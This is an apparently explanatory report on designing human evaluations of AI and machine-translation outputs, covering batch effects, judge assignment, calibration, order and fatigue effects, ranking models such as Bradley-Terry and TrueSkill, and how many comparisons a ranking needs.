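Comparison can still be quicker than detailed scoring. For the long legal answers in *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare outputs and 4.73 minutes to score one against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. But scoring against a rubric involves many separate judgments, so this doesn't show that comparing two answers is quicker than judging one. When eight people judged image captions for *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing two captions was not significantly faster than rating one, because there was about twice as much to read.

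Showing several outputs on one screen may save less time for chat answers than for translations. A translation judge has to read a source about as long as each output, so reading it once instead of three times saves a lot of time. A chat prompt is often a single line, so a judge comparing four 500-word answers still has to read about 2,000 words, however the developer arranges them. Putting the answers on one screen would save more time when the judge also has to study a long document or check facts that all the answers mention.

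## Dividing many outputs among judges: unequal batches and long sessions

At 500 words each, the developer's 1,200 answers come to 600,000 words, or about 40 hours of reading, not counting the time to score them. One person could read them in a working week, but the result would then depend on that person's taste. The developer therefore has to divide the answers among several judges. If one judge gives lower scores than another, that judge may be harsher or may have been given worse answers, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

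WMT ran into this problem in 2019. Until then, a batch of 100 usually held single sentences from nearly all the systems. That year, for many language pairs, WMT began showing judges whole documents, each translated by one system, because some mistakes are visible only in context. Documents often have more than ten sentences, so with ten or more systems, a batch of 100 may not have room for every system. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, counted which systems shared batches in the 2019 English-to-Lithuanian task. MSRA-MASS-c and ONLINE-A each appeared in 44 batches, but the human translation was in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's batches and only 19 of ONLINE-A's.

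### How the rest of a batch changes a score

This matters because WMT's official ranking used z-scores, which compare each score with the average of everything else the judge scored. Knowles gives three batches of four translations, each containing a raw score of 50:

| Raw scores in the batch | Average | z-score of a 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 37.5 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | −0.39 |

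The second batch might include a damaged translation that WMT added as a check, and the third an excellent human translation. If all three judges have the same standards, the translations that scored 50 are equally good, and the z-scores wrongly separate them. If the third judge is more lenient than the others, −0.39 is a fair correction. Nobody can tell these cases apart unless the judges have also scored some of the same translations.

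Knowles recalculated 46 WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020 to check how often this had affected real results. If z-scores corrected only for differences between judges, removing one system from the data would leave the others in the same order. The table shows how many rankings changed.

| What Knowles removed | Order changed, single sentences | Order changed, document context | Clusters changed, single sentences | Clusters changed, document context |
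|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

Removing the human translations therefore changed the significance clusters in nearly half of the rankings made with document context, but in fewer than 5% of those made without it. To rule out data loss as the cause, Knowles also kept the human translations and divided their raw scores by amounts from 1.25 to 10, to simulate replacing them with a mediocre or terrible system. Rankings made with document context again changed more often, though the largest reductions also changed some of those made without it.

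In the 2020 English-to-German task, a system called AFRL was slightly ahead of PROMT_NMT, and both were in the same cluster. Dividing the human translations' scores by a constant changed how the two systems compared, even though their own raw scores stayed the same. Dividing by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead, and dividing by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead. Dividing by 4 or 10 returned them to one cluster, with PROMT_NMT first.

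Knowles picked that case because it was dramatic. Many of the other changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places, but they count the same in the table as a large reordering. The two kinds of ranking also differed in language, year and judges. For translations out of English, the software treated each batch as if a new judge had scored it, which makes averages less reliable. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the human translations also changed the order in 8 of the 9 document-context rankings from Mechanical Turk, where the software tracked individual workers.

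Five-way rankings had the same problem of unequal opponents, which WMT had hoped to avoid by using direct assessment. A developer could also run into it if one of the twelve versions is far better or worse than the others and some versions share more batches with it.

### Judging every system on the same items

When batches are uneven, systems may also be judged on different items. In the English-to-Lithuanian data, most systems did well on some documents and badly on others, so a system could rank lower because its sample happened to contain the hard documents.

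*Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Lo and Knowles, 2023) reports that for some language pairs, WMT's judges scored as little as 12.5% of the test set, with a separate sample for each system. With a test set of 1,000 sentences, two random samples of 125 would share only about 16 sentences.

To study sampling without the noise of human judges, Lo and Knowles used automatic scoring programs to rank the systems on a sample and on the full test set. With one program, YiSi-1, the sample typically gave a different order from the full set in 34 of 43 language pairs when they drew whole documents separately for each system. The number fell to 18 when they used the same extracts for every system, drawn in proportion to each document's length.

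The second method also spread the sample over more documents, so the improvement may not come entirely from using the same extracts. The second method did no better than WMT's older practice of drawing single sentences separately for each system. Separate samples seem to do the most harm when they consist of large blocks, because a few hard documents can then make up much of one system's sample.

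A shared sample can still misrepresent the test set. In 2022, WMT tried to have judges score the same extracts for every system, but limited each extract to about ten sentences. In the Ukrainian-to-Czech task, documents of 50 sentences or more made up 19% of the test set but only 4% of the sample. A developer who took one short extract from each conversation would under-represent long conversations.

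### One judge for all the outputs of an item

Even when organisers test every system on the same items, they have to decide who judges which outputs. Riley and colleagues studied 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, and had three professional translators apply MQM to every output. The 181 source documents yielded nearly 140,000 ratings of single segments, usually sentences. Because every output had three sets of ratings, the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by varying whose ratings they used.

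They compared these simulated studies by stable ranking probability (SRP). Suppose one study finds A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D. A second study confirms these results if A again has a better average than B, and C than D. The second study's differences don't have to be significant, but a single reversal counts as failure.

SRP = (ordered pairs of studies in which the second keeps the direction of every significant difference in the first) / (all ordered pairs of studies)

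The pairs are ordered because each study takes a turn as the first. The measure is strict. If a study finds 60 significant differences and each has a 99% chance of keeping its direction, all 60 will do so only about 55% of the time, assuming they are independent. Riley and colleagues preferred this measure to Kendall's tau because pairs of systems that were easy to tell apart dominated tau, so it differed little between good and bad designs.

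SRP could give a very noisy design a high score, because a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically. Such passes were probably rare here, because many of the systems differed enough for almost every simulated study to find significant differences between them.

Giving all the outputs for a document to the same judge produced a very large gain, roughly doubling SRP in the English-to-German data compared with assigning outputs with no rule. Riley and colleagues also tried giving each judge equal numbers of outputs from every system, but not necessarily for the same documents. This was much better than having no rule, though generally not as good as keeping each document's outputs together.

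Suppose two judges share the answers to ten prompts, and one scores 10 points lower than the other. If the harsh judge gets seven of version 3's answers and three of version 4's, version 3's average drops by 7 points and version 4's by 3, which creates a false gap of 4 points. Giving each judge five answers from each version removes the gap, unless the harsh judge is harsh only about some kinds of material, such as informal writing. When one judge scores all twelve answers to a prompt, harshness about that prompt affects every version equally.

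Riley and colleagues' judges each scored every system's version of about 80 or 90 documents, more than 1,100 translations in all. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, consider this arrangement infeasible because judges would tire of reading the same sentence repeatedly, especially when systems produce similar translations. Riley and colleagues didn't measure whether their judges' attention suffered, and those judges were professionals who regularly did this kind of work. Still, the gain in stability was large enough that some tiredness seems acceptable, at least with professional judges.

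The evidence for giving all judges equal workloads is weaker. Equal shares made the English-to-German rankings more stable, but very unequal shares did better in the English-to-Chinese data. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese judges agreeing well on the overall order of the systems but poorly on individual documents. When one judge rated nearly all of a large set of documents, disagreements about individual documents averaged out, and it mattered little who that judge was. When three judges split the work, each covered fewer documents and the results varied more.

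That explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and judges were also assigned to documents differently in the two datasets. The researchers still recommend giving judges equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement. Equal shares also limit how much one judge's taste can affect the result.

Converting scores to z-scores helped most when the rest of the design was poor. With equal workloads and one judge for all the outputs of a document, the gain was modest for Chinese and, in the larger studies, small for German. When Riley and colleagues assigned outputs without any rule, z-scores helped significantly, and for Chinese they could make up for the lack of grouping. This makes sense because a balanced design already spreads each judge's harshness evenly.

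Riley and colleagues also asked whether it is better to have two judges rate each output or to have one judge rate each output on twice as many documents. With the same total number of ratings, one rating per output consistently gave more stable rankings. A simple model shows why. Suppose each system gets B ratings in total, with r ratings per output, so that the ratings cover B/r items:

variance of the system's average = (r × V(items) + V(judges)) / B

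Here V(items) is the variance in a system's performance across items, and V(judges) is the variance of a judge's error on a single rating. With made-up values of 100 for V(items), 400 for V(judges) and 100 for B, the variance of the system's average is 5 with one rating per output and 6 with two. A second rating of the same output averages out some of the judges' error, but rating a new output does this equally well and also averages out some of the variation between items.

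The model assumes that judges' errors are independent and that new items cost nothing. If a developer has only 50 good prompts, rating each answer twice is better than adding 50 bad prompts. Repeated ratings are also necessary when the score of an individual output matters. Riley and colleagues warn that their recommendations may not suit other tasks or less expert judges.

### A batch that every judge scores

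If each judge rates different items, the organisers can't measure how much the judges agree. Knowles suggested having every judge score one common calibration batch. WMT tried this in 2022 for six language pairs, with 8 to 17 judges per pair scoring the same 100 or so sentences.

Knowles and Lo found that judges used the 0 to 100 slider in very different ways when scoring identical sentences. One English-to-Japanese judge never gave less than 52. Another gave almost every sentence a score close to one of the marks on the slider, and in an extreme case, a judge used only the five scores from 83 to 87. If a judge effectively uses four grades, converting the scores to z-scores can't add finer distinctions. Judges mostly kept the same habits in later batches, so organisers can use a calibration batch to identify early who needs clearer instructions.

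Judges agreed poorly for some languages. The median Spearman correlation between two judges ranged from 0.14 (English-to-Chinese) to 0.48 (English-to-Czech), and some pairs of judges had a correlation of about zero. The organisers could drop judges who disagree with the rest, but Knowles and Lo point out that this might remove legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

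Calibration batches also make z-scores more reliable. If the organisers calculate each judge's average and standard deviation from the common batch, any differences in these figures between judges must come from the judges, because they all scored the same material. When WMT instead calculated the average separately for each batch, two translations could get different z-scores even if the same judge had given them the same raw score. In most cases the effect was small, and the Spearman correlation between a judge's raw scores and z-scores was above 0.9, but the lowest correlation was 0.76.

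Calibration takes up a smaller share of a judge's work when the judge scores more sentences afterwards. The median English-to-Chinese judge scored another 3,600 sentences, so a calibration batch of 100 was under 3% of the work. The median English-to-Japanese judge scored another 800, so the same batch was 11%. In *Consistent Human Evaluation*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) went further and used calibration to make scores comparable across up to 14 language pairs.

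A calibration batch has to resemble the rest of the material, because judges may score differently when they see much better or worse outputs. It also shows judges' standards only when they score it. Knowles and Lo couldn't tell from their data whether judges shift those standards as they work.

### Order, learning and tiredness

The output a judge has just scored can affect the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured this in direct assessments of Spanish-to-English translations. There were 12 batches of 100, and at least 15 crowd workers scored each batch. The researchers fitted this model to the standardised scores:

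score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × quality + error

The measure of a translation's quality was its average score from at least 15 reliable workers. If workers judged each translation purely on its merits, β₁ would be zero. For reliable workers it was 0.030, so a translation scored 0.03 standard deviations higher when the one before it had scored one standard deviation higher. For workers who had failed the quality checks, β₁ was 0.192.

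Mathur and colleagues also report that translations scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one, which they think could be enough to change the ranking of systems. The gap looks too large to be an order effect alone. A β₁ of 0.03 would produce a gap of only about 0.07, and the comparison apparently didn't adjust for the quality of the translations that came next.

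Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. The researchers propose giving each judge a separate random order, so that the effect becomes noise and averages out. This requires nothing extra, so a developer should do it whatever the true size of the effect.

The direction of the effect can vary. In two other tasks, where workers chose between two answers, giving one answer made them less likely to give it again on the next question. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that people's judgements changed with the order of the items.

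Planted errors can lower the scores of intact sentences that follow them. Knowles and Lo compared judges' scores for the same sentence in an ordinary translated document and in a copy where WMT had damaged some of the other sentences. Intact sentences that came after a damaged one scored 1.9 points lower on average than in the ordinary document, while those that came before any damage scored about the same in both. There was a similar effect in data from 2019 and 2020, but not in data from 2021. Since the checks can lower a careful judge's scores, it would be sensible to leave everything in a damaged document out of the systems' averages.

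The effect of the previous score weakened over the course of a batch. For reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Workers seem to have been learning how to use the scale. If they had been getting tired and careless, one would expect the effect to grow.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, found signs that judges both learned and tired within about an hour. Twenty translators and researchers scored the same 100 machine translations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a reference. Agreement was highest for translations 20 to 40, and each judge's scores varied less towards the end. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that tired judges were giving similar scores to everything, and recommend training judges beforehand and giving them smaller batches.

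That may be right, but scores can also narrow because judges have settled on a standard. If everyone saw the translations in the same order, the last ones may have been more alike in quality. An experiment that randomised the order and planted known errors early and late in the session could distinguish between these explanations.

Studies of longer projects are mixed too, and they don't concern AI outputs:

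- In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled some texts again after a long round of work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that they had become faster, while agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327.
- Agreement fell from batch to batch when people labelled sentiment in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá texts, according to *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), but the original researchers didn't investigate why.
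- People describing images for *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025) worked in ten-minute rounds, and their speed dropped from 0.40 to 0.25 units of meaning per second in the fourth. This may be tiredness, but producing descriptions is a different task from judging them.

The first of these studies also found that people agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels (0.442). They could have been careless, or they could have learned something and changed their minds. The same ambiguity affects any test in which judges repeat work after a long interval.

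### Evidence from repeated choices in surveys

Researchers have studied tiredness more systematically in surveys that ask people to make a series of choices, for example between journeys with different prices and travel times. They usually model the value of an option as

U = α × V + ε

where V is the part of the value that comes from the option's price, travel time and other features, ε is random error, and α shows how strongly the features affect the choice. If V is one unit higher for the first of two options, a person chooses it 73% of the time when α is 1 and 62% of the time when α is 0.5. A falling α over the course of a survey is therefore a sign of tiredness or boredom, and a rising α is a sign of learning.

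In 1994 Bradley and Daly found that α fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 choices, and many researchers have cited this as a reason to keep surveys short. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) tested this on several surveys of up to 16 choices from different countries. The choices appeared in random order, so hard questions didn't always come last. They found no clear downward trend in α in any of the surveys, so the original warning, which Daly also co-authored, was probably overstated.

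The earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, answers became more consistent over the first nine choices and less consistent after that. In another, the sixteenth answer was the most reliable. Answers to a survey with 96 choices also improved and then got worse. In a comparison of survey methods, the quality of answers declined online but not by post.

Most of these studies followed the same people through one survey, which makes tiredness hard to separate from learning. Bech and colleagues instead gave different groups 5, 9, 13 or 17 choices. Compared with the group given 5, the group given 9 was more consistent and the group given 17 was slightly less consistent. Another experiment found no significant difference between people who made four choices and people who made eight.

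These results are a good reason not to assume that judgement collapses after a dozen tasks. They don't show that a judge can read a dozen long chat answers without tiring, because choosing between two journeys takes much less reading. Survey respondents also only have to state a preference, whereas a judge may have to find a factual mistake in a long answer. The studies by Mathur and colleagues, Fomicheva and Specia, and Knowles and Lo looked at AI outputs, but these were mostly short translations, and none of the studies randomly assigned judges to short and long sessions.

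If a judge scores all twelve answers to a prompt, as Riley and colleagues' results suggest, reading them takes about 24 minutes at 250 words a minute. Two prompts therefore fill most of an hour, and the judge could take a break between them without splitting up the answers to either prompt. If each judge sees the answers in a different random order, tiredness will add noise but won't consistently put the same version at a disadvantage. The developer could also measure the effect of tiredness by asking judges to rescore a few answers from the calibration batch at the start and end of later sessions.

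## Statistical ranking models and the number of judgements they need

Organisers have to turn thousands of judges' comparisons into one ranking of systems. The simplest method is to rank systems by win rate, but a system's win rate depends on which opponents it met. Statistical ranking models avoid this problem by estimating a score for every system from all the results at once. Organisers can also use these models to work out in advance how many comparisons they will need for a given number of systems. The number of comparisons can rise much faster than the number of systems.

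### The Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, every system has a score, s. The probability that a judge prefers system i's output to system j's is

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

The win rate between two systems depends only on the difference between their scores. Systems with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A program finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. Leaderboards often convert these scores to the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

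The model can rank two systems that judges never compared directly. Suppose judges prefer A to B by 90 to 30 and B to C by 80 to 40, and nobody compares A with C. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. Under the model, these odds multiply, so A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The uncertainty in the two comparisons also combines, so with this much data the 95% interval for A's win rate against C runs from about 77% to 91%.

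Beating a strong opponent raises a system's score more than beating a weak one, which corrects for the unequal opponents in WMT's five-way rankings. But a chain of comparisons has to connect any two systems. If a developer compares versions 1 to 6 only with each other, and versions 7 to 12 only with each other, no model can merge the two lists. The plain model also gives no finite score to a system that wins or loses every comparison. This happens in Lopez's example with four systems and perfect judges, where A never loses and D never wins. Organisers can prevent it by starting from a mild assumption that all the systems are similar.

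Inferring how A compares with C from their comparisons with B is reliable only if quality is a single dimension. If A beats B because it is more accurate, and B beats C because it is more polite, those results give little evidence of how a judge would choose between A and C. The model also cannot represent a true cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it places all systems on a single scale.

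*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven text-to-speech systems using over 120,000 comparisons by more than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages. Speech 2.8 HD supports only two of the ten languages, but the statistical model still placed it fifth overall. That rank is fair only if the other systems keep the same relative quality in the eight languages that Speech 2.8 HD doesn't support. The gaps between systems also depended on the type of sentence. Sonic 3 led Bulbul V3 Beta by 37 points when numbers and acronyms were written out as words, but by only 1 point when the sentences contained raw numerals and formulas.

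The model also treats judges as interchangeable. If half the judges always prefer A to B and the other half always prefer B to A, the two systems get equal scores, as if everyone had found them equally good. People can differ this sharply about harm. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request about covertly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities. People's ratings of its harmfulness ranged from 0 to 100, with an average of about 51.

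### TrueSkill

Microsoft developed TrueSkill, which WMT and the E2E challenge both used, to match players of similar skill on its Xbox Live gaming service. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe each player's skill by a mean, which is the current best estimate, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. A new player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33.

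Suppose two new systems, A and B, are compared and a judge prefers A's output. With Microsoft's settings and no ties, A's mean rises to 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. If A also wins the second comparison, each mean moves by only 1.8 points because the result was expected, whereas a win for B would move each mean by 5.7 points. These changes get smaller as the standard deviations fall, so one upset hardly affects a system that has already been compared many times.

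Xbox Live ranks players by the mean minus three standard deviations, so a new player starts at 0, and A would have 7.6 after its first win. A developer could rank versions this way to stop a barely tested one from reaching the top after a few lucky wins. Microsoft also adds a little uncertainty before each game because players improve with practice. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't improve, so the developer can leave out the added uncertainty.

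The choice of ranking model probably matters less than the amount of data. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with the older Elo system from chess on thousands of games of *Halo 2*. In games where eight players all fought each other, TrueSkill predicted the wrong order for 30.8% of player pairs, and Elo did so for 32.1%. In games between small teams, Elo did slightly better.

### How the budget grows with the field

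A fixed budget soon thins out when the number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. If a developer spreads 6,000 comparisons evenly, 6 systems get 400 per pair and 30 systems get about 14. For two nearly equal systems that meet n times, the standard error of the win rate is

0.5 / √n

This rises from 2.5 percentage points with 6 systems to about 13.5 points with 30. A system that truly wins 60% of the time will still fail to win a majority of 14 comparisons about 31% of the time.

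That calculation uses only the direct comparisons between the two systems. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges' verdicts on A against C and on B against C also help to order A and B. The errors of both results add up, so this indirect route is worth only about half as much as n direct comparisons. There is one such route through each of the other N − 2 systems. If M is the total number of comparisons, the evidence about A and B is worth

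n + (N − 2) × n/2 = nN/2 = M/(N − 1)

direct comparisons. For 30 systems that comes to 207 instead of 14, which cuts the standard error to 3.5 points. For 6 systems the standard error is 1.4 points. A large field is therefore much less of a problem than the number of pairs suggests, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

The other difficulty is that neighbours get closer together. Suppose the systems' scores are evenly spaced over a fixed range, R, so that neighbours are R/(N − 1) apart. When two systems are nearly equal, the better one's win rate exceeds 50% by about a quarter of the difference in scores. For that excess to be twice its standard error, the developer needs

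R / (4(N − 1)) = 2 × 0.5 × √((N − 1)/M)

M = 16(N − 1)³ / R²

The total number of comparisons therefore grows roughly as the cube of the number of systems, N, so doubling N requires about eight times as many. The number of direct-assessment scores needed grows at about the same rate.

In the table below, the best system beats the worst 80% of the time, which makes R about 1.39. The standard errors are for a budget of 6,000 comparisons, and the last column gives the total number of comparisons needed to separate neighbours by two standard errors.

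| Systems | Comparisons per pair | Standard error, direct comparisons only (points) | Standard error, all comparisons (points) | Total needed to separate neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 91 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 11,000 |
| 24 | 22 | 10.7 | 3.1 | 101,000 |
| 30 | 14 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 203,000 |

Even with these totals, each pair of adjacent systems has about a 2% chance of being ranked in the wrong order. Most real evaluations need larger totals, because the calculation assumes that there are no ties and that every comparison is independent. The ten comparisons from a five-way screen are not independent.

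The fixed range is the most important assumption. It is reasonable when a developer adds more checkpoints of the same model, since they will probably fall between the existing ones. If the new systems are worse than all the old ones, they widen the range, and the gaps between neighbours can stay the same. The total number of judgements then grows only roughly in proportion to N. A developer who needs only the best version can also ignore close pairs at the bottom of the ranking.

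### Simulated campaigns

We can rarely tell from a real evaluation how many pairs of systems are in the wrong order, because nobody knows the correct order. In *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, Koehn (2012) therefore simulated systems of known quality. His program gave each system an average quality between 0 and 10, then drew the quality of each output from a bell curve around that average. It ranked five randomly chosen systems at a time, as WMT did. Koehn set the width of the bell curve so that the simulation separated about as many pairs of systems as the real 2012 campaign.

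With 15 systems and 10,000 pairwise comparisons, a simple win rate without ties put 13.2% of system pairs in the wrong order, or about 14 of 105. Five times as many comparisons (50,000) only about halved the errors, to 6.4%, or about 7 pairs. Averaging the win rate over opponents made almost no difference because the random draw was already fairly even.

Lopez's method, which looks for the order that contradicts the fewest judgements, got 17.6% of the pairs wrong with 10,000 comparisons. This supports WMT's decision to keep win rates. However, the simulated systems differ only in overall quality, so any cycles among them are due to chance. If real systems have weaknesses that show up against particular rivals, the simulation doesn't test how well either method ranks them.

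Koehn also estimated how many comparisons it takes to find a significant difference in a given share of the pairs. These are his figures for a typical WMT campaign:

| Systems | Pairs | Half of pairs separated | 70% separated | 90% separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 150,000 |
| 12 | 66 | 7,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
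| 15 | 105 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 350,000 |

Separating 70% of the pairs takes about 290 to 380 comparisons per pair for every N, so the total grows roughly as the square of N. The total doesn't grow as the cube because Koehn's target is a share of all pairs, including many that are far apart. His test also ignores indirect evidence. The last column shows how many more comparisons the close pairs need. Going from 70% to 90% takes about nine times as many.

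These systems differ more in quality than versions of one assistant are likely to. A system at the top of Koehn's scale beats one at the bottom about 99% of the time.

Koehn writes that about 13,000 comparisons were enough to separate some 70% of the pairs of systems in the 2012 French-to-English task, which had 15 systems, but his table gives 50% for 12,000. The table is probably right, since the organisers of that campaign could usually separate only about 40% of pairs in tasks of this size.

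Koehn also tested a way to show how uncertain each system's rank is, much like the one the E2E organisers later used. The method ranks the systems on 1,000 random samples of the collected comparisons and drops the 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks for each system. With 15 systems, the remaining ranks covered an average of 4.6 places with 10,000 comparisons and 2.9 with 50,000. The true rank fell outside the range 2% to 3% of the time.

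In the real data from 2012, more judgements also separated the systems into more groups. With about 22,000 comparisons, the 13 English-to-Czech systems formed six groups, while with about 13,000, the 15 French-to-English systems formed only two, one of which contained a single system. Koehn concluded that WMT should collect two to three times as many judgements.

### High correlations with the neighbours out of order

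A ranking of many systems can have an excellent rank correlation and still be wrong about every close pair. Suppose an evaluation of 30 systems swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every system is in the wrong place. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank errors) / (N(N² − 1))

Each of the 30 systems is off by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 30 and Spearman's ρ is 0.993. Kendall's tau is 0.93. With six systems each off by one place, ρ is 0.83 and tau is only 0.60. The correlation is higher in the larger field because it contains many pairs that are far apart in rank and still in the correct order.

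The 30 evenly spaced systems in the earlier table show how ordinary random error can cause this. With 6,000 comparisons, about 37% of neighbouring pairs (10 or 11 of the 29) would come out in the wrong order, but only about 6% of all 435 pairs would, which gives a tau of 0.88. That would be good enough to find a group of strong versions, but not to choose between the top two.

In their speech study, Anand and colleagues measured how much data it takes to get a stable ranking, which they defined as one with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from the full data. With 200 listeners, ranking three systems took about 500 sentences, while ranking five or seven took about 1,000. The researchers spread the sentences evenly over the languages, so 1,000 sentences means only about 100 per language.

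When they varied the number of listeners instead, seven systems reached the target with about 100 listeners, while five systems needed about 200. This probably doesn't mean that larger fields are easier to rank. The target is easier to reach with seven systems because swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ to 0.964, compared with 0.90 for five systems. The choice of systems in each group may also have affected the result.

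The scores were imprecise even though the order was stable. With 100 listeners, the 95% intervals for the seven systems were 21.5 points wide on average. In the full data, Eleven Labs V3 led Sonic 3 by 5.5 points, which Anand and colleagues treated as a tie. On the usual Elo scale, that lead is a win rate of 50.8%. Most developers could choose either system and would have little reason to pay for more comparisons.

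### When the systems are close in quality

The calculations so far assume that close pairs only require more data. But judges also disagree more about close pairs, according to Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. Five experts ranked long reports that AI research assistants had written in answer to scientific questions. Each expert read three reports for a question and awarded gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set of three.

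| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| Two best | 55.3% |
| Three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |

Agreement on the two best systems was about as low as agreement on all six, so how similar the systems are seems to matter more than how many there are. This fits with a drop in agreement at WMT in 2016, in a task that included several versions of one system.

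The evidence is thin, though, because the 600 pairs of reports were spread over 15 possible pairs of systems, or about 40 for each. The agreement rates of 73.1% and 55.3% therefore have standard errors of around 7 or 8 points, and a good part of the difference between them could be chance. A tie called by only one of the two experts also counted as a disagreement, which lowers agreement most for systems that really are alike.

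Long reports also take longer to compare. A set of three comparisons took 45 to 50 minutes. At that pace, the 11,000 comparisons needed to separate twelve evenly spaced systems would take about 2,900 hours. Chat answers are usually shorter than research reports, but a developer with twelve similar versions would still do better not to try to rank them all.

### Choosing pairs as the results come in

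Evaluators can save judgements by no longer comparing systems whose order is already clear. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one system wins. An even match therefore gives about 2.8 times as much information as one in which the stronger system has a 90% chance of winning. Herbrich and colleagues point out that matching players of similar skill gives the players a better game and the program the most information.

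Suppose the developer has 6,000 comparisons for twelve versions. With equal shares, each version takes part in 1,000. The developer could instead use 2,000 comparisons on all twelve, drop the six lowest-ranked, and use the other 4,000 on the rest. Each remaining version would then take part in about 1,667 comparisons in total. However, a good version may be dropped early by chance, and the order of the bottom six will remain uncertain.

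Comparing every pair is impractical with hundreds of checkpoints, since a thousand systems make 499,500 pairs. Shi and colleagues gave each object only a limited number of opponents and found that about 50 to 60 comparisons per object worked well. Their judges were AI models, so human judges may need a different number. With an average of 55 comparisons per system, a win rate has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to place systems on a rough scale but not to order those close together.

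Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, tested a stopping rule on existing human judgements of chatbots, summaries and translations. They added judgements in batches and dropped each pair of systems as soon as the difference between them was significant. The rule used 59% of the available judgements for chatbots, 43% for summaries and 34% for translations.

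The rule gave the same result as the full data on 93% of the system pairs for chatbots and 96% for summaries. For translations it agreed on only 65%, and in all the other cases it found a significant difference where the full data had shown none. Deriu and colleagues suggest that their method found more differences because it added automatic scores to the human judgements, but it found just as many with human judgements alone.

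Testing for a difference repeatedly as judgements come in raises the chance of finding a false one. If a developer tests two identical systems after each of ten equal batches of judgements and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false difference is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test. A developer who wants to stop early should therefore set a stricter threshold at each check.

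Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, also warn that adaptively chosen judgements can give biased results when reused to evaluate a new search system. They propose fixing the probability of drawing each item in advance and correcting for it afterwards. If one item is four times as likely to be drawn as another, each judgement on it counts a quarter as much. In their tests on search results, this generally cut the number of judgements at least in half compared with earlier sampling methods. The developer could use the same approach to judge informative prompts more often and still reuse the results to evaluate version 13.

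### Automatic scores and AI assistance

Automatic scores are unreliable on their own, although their low cost makes them attractive for comparing easy pairs of systems. Deriu and colleagues found that they matched human judgements on only about half of the system pairs. In most of the errors, the automatic scores showed a significant difference that the human judgements did not support. But they also reversed the human order in 7% of pairs for translations, 10% for chatbots and 19% for summaries.

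The researchers then combined the human and automatic judgements. They counted how often the program recorded a tie or a loss when people had judged the same output a win. They used these error rates to correct the program's verdicts on the remaining outputs, so an inaccurate program had little influence.

This removed nearly all the reversals but saved few human judgements. Compared with the stopping rule alone, automatic scores reduced the share of judgements needed by 6 to 10 percentage points for chatbots, 1 to 4 for summaries and at most 1 for translations. Most of the saving came from stopping early, which requires no automatic scores. Newer automatic judges may do better, but the developer would need to measure their error rates on the versions being compared, because the same judge can make different mistakes with different systems.

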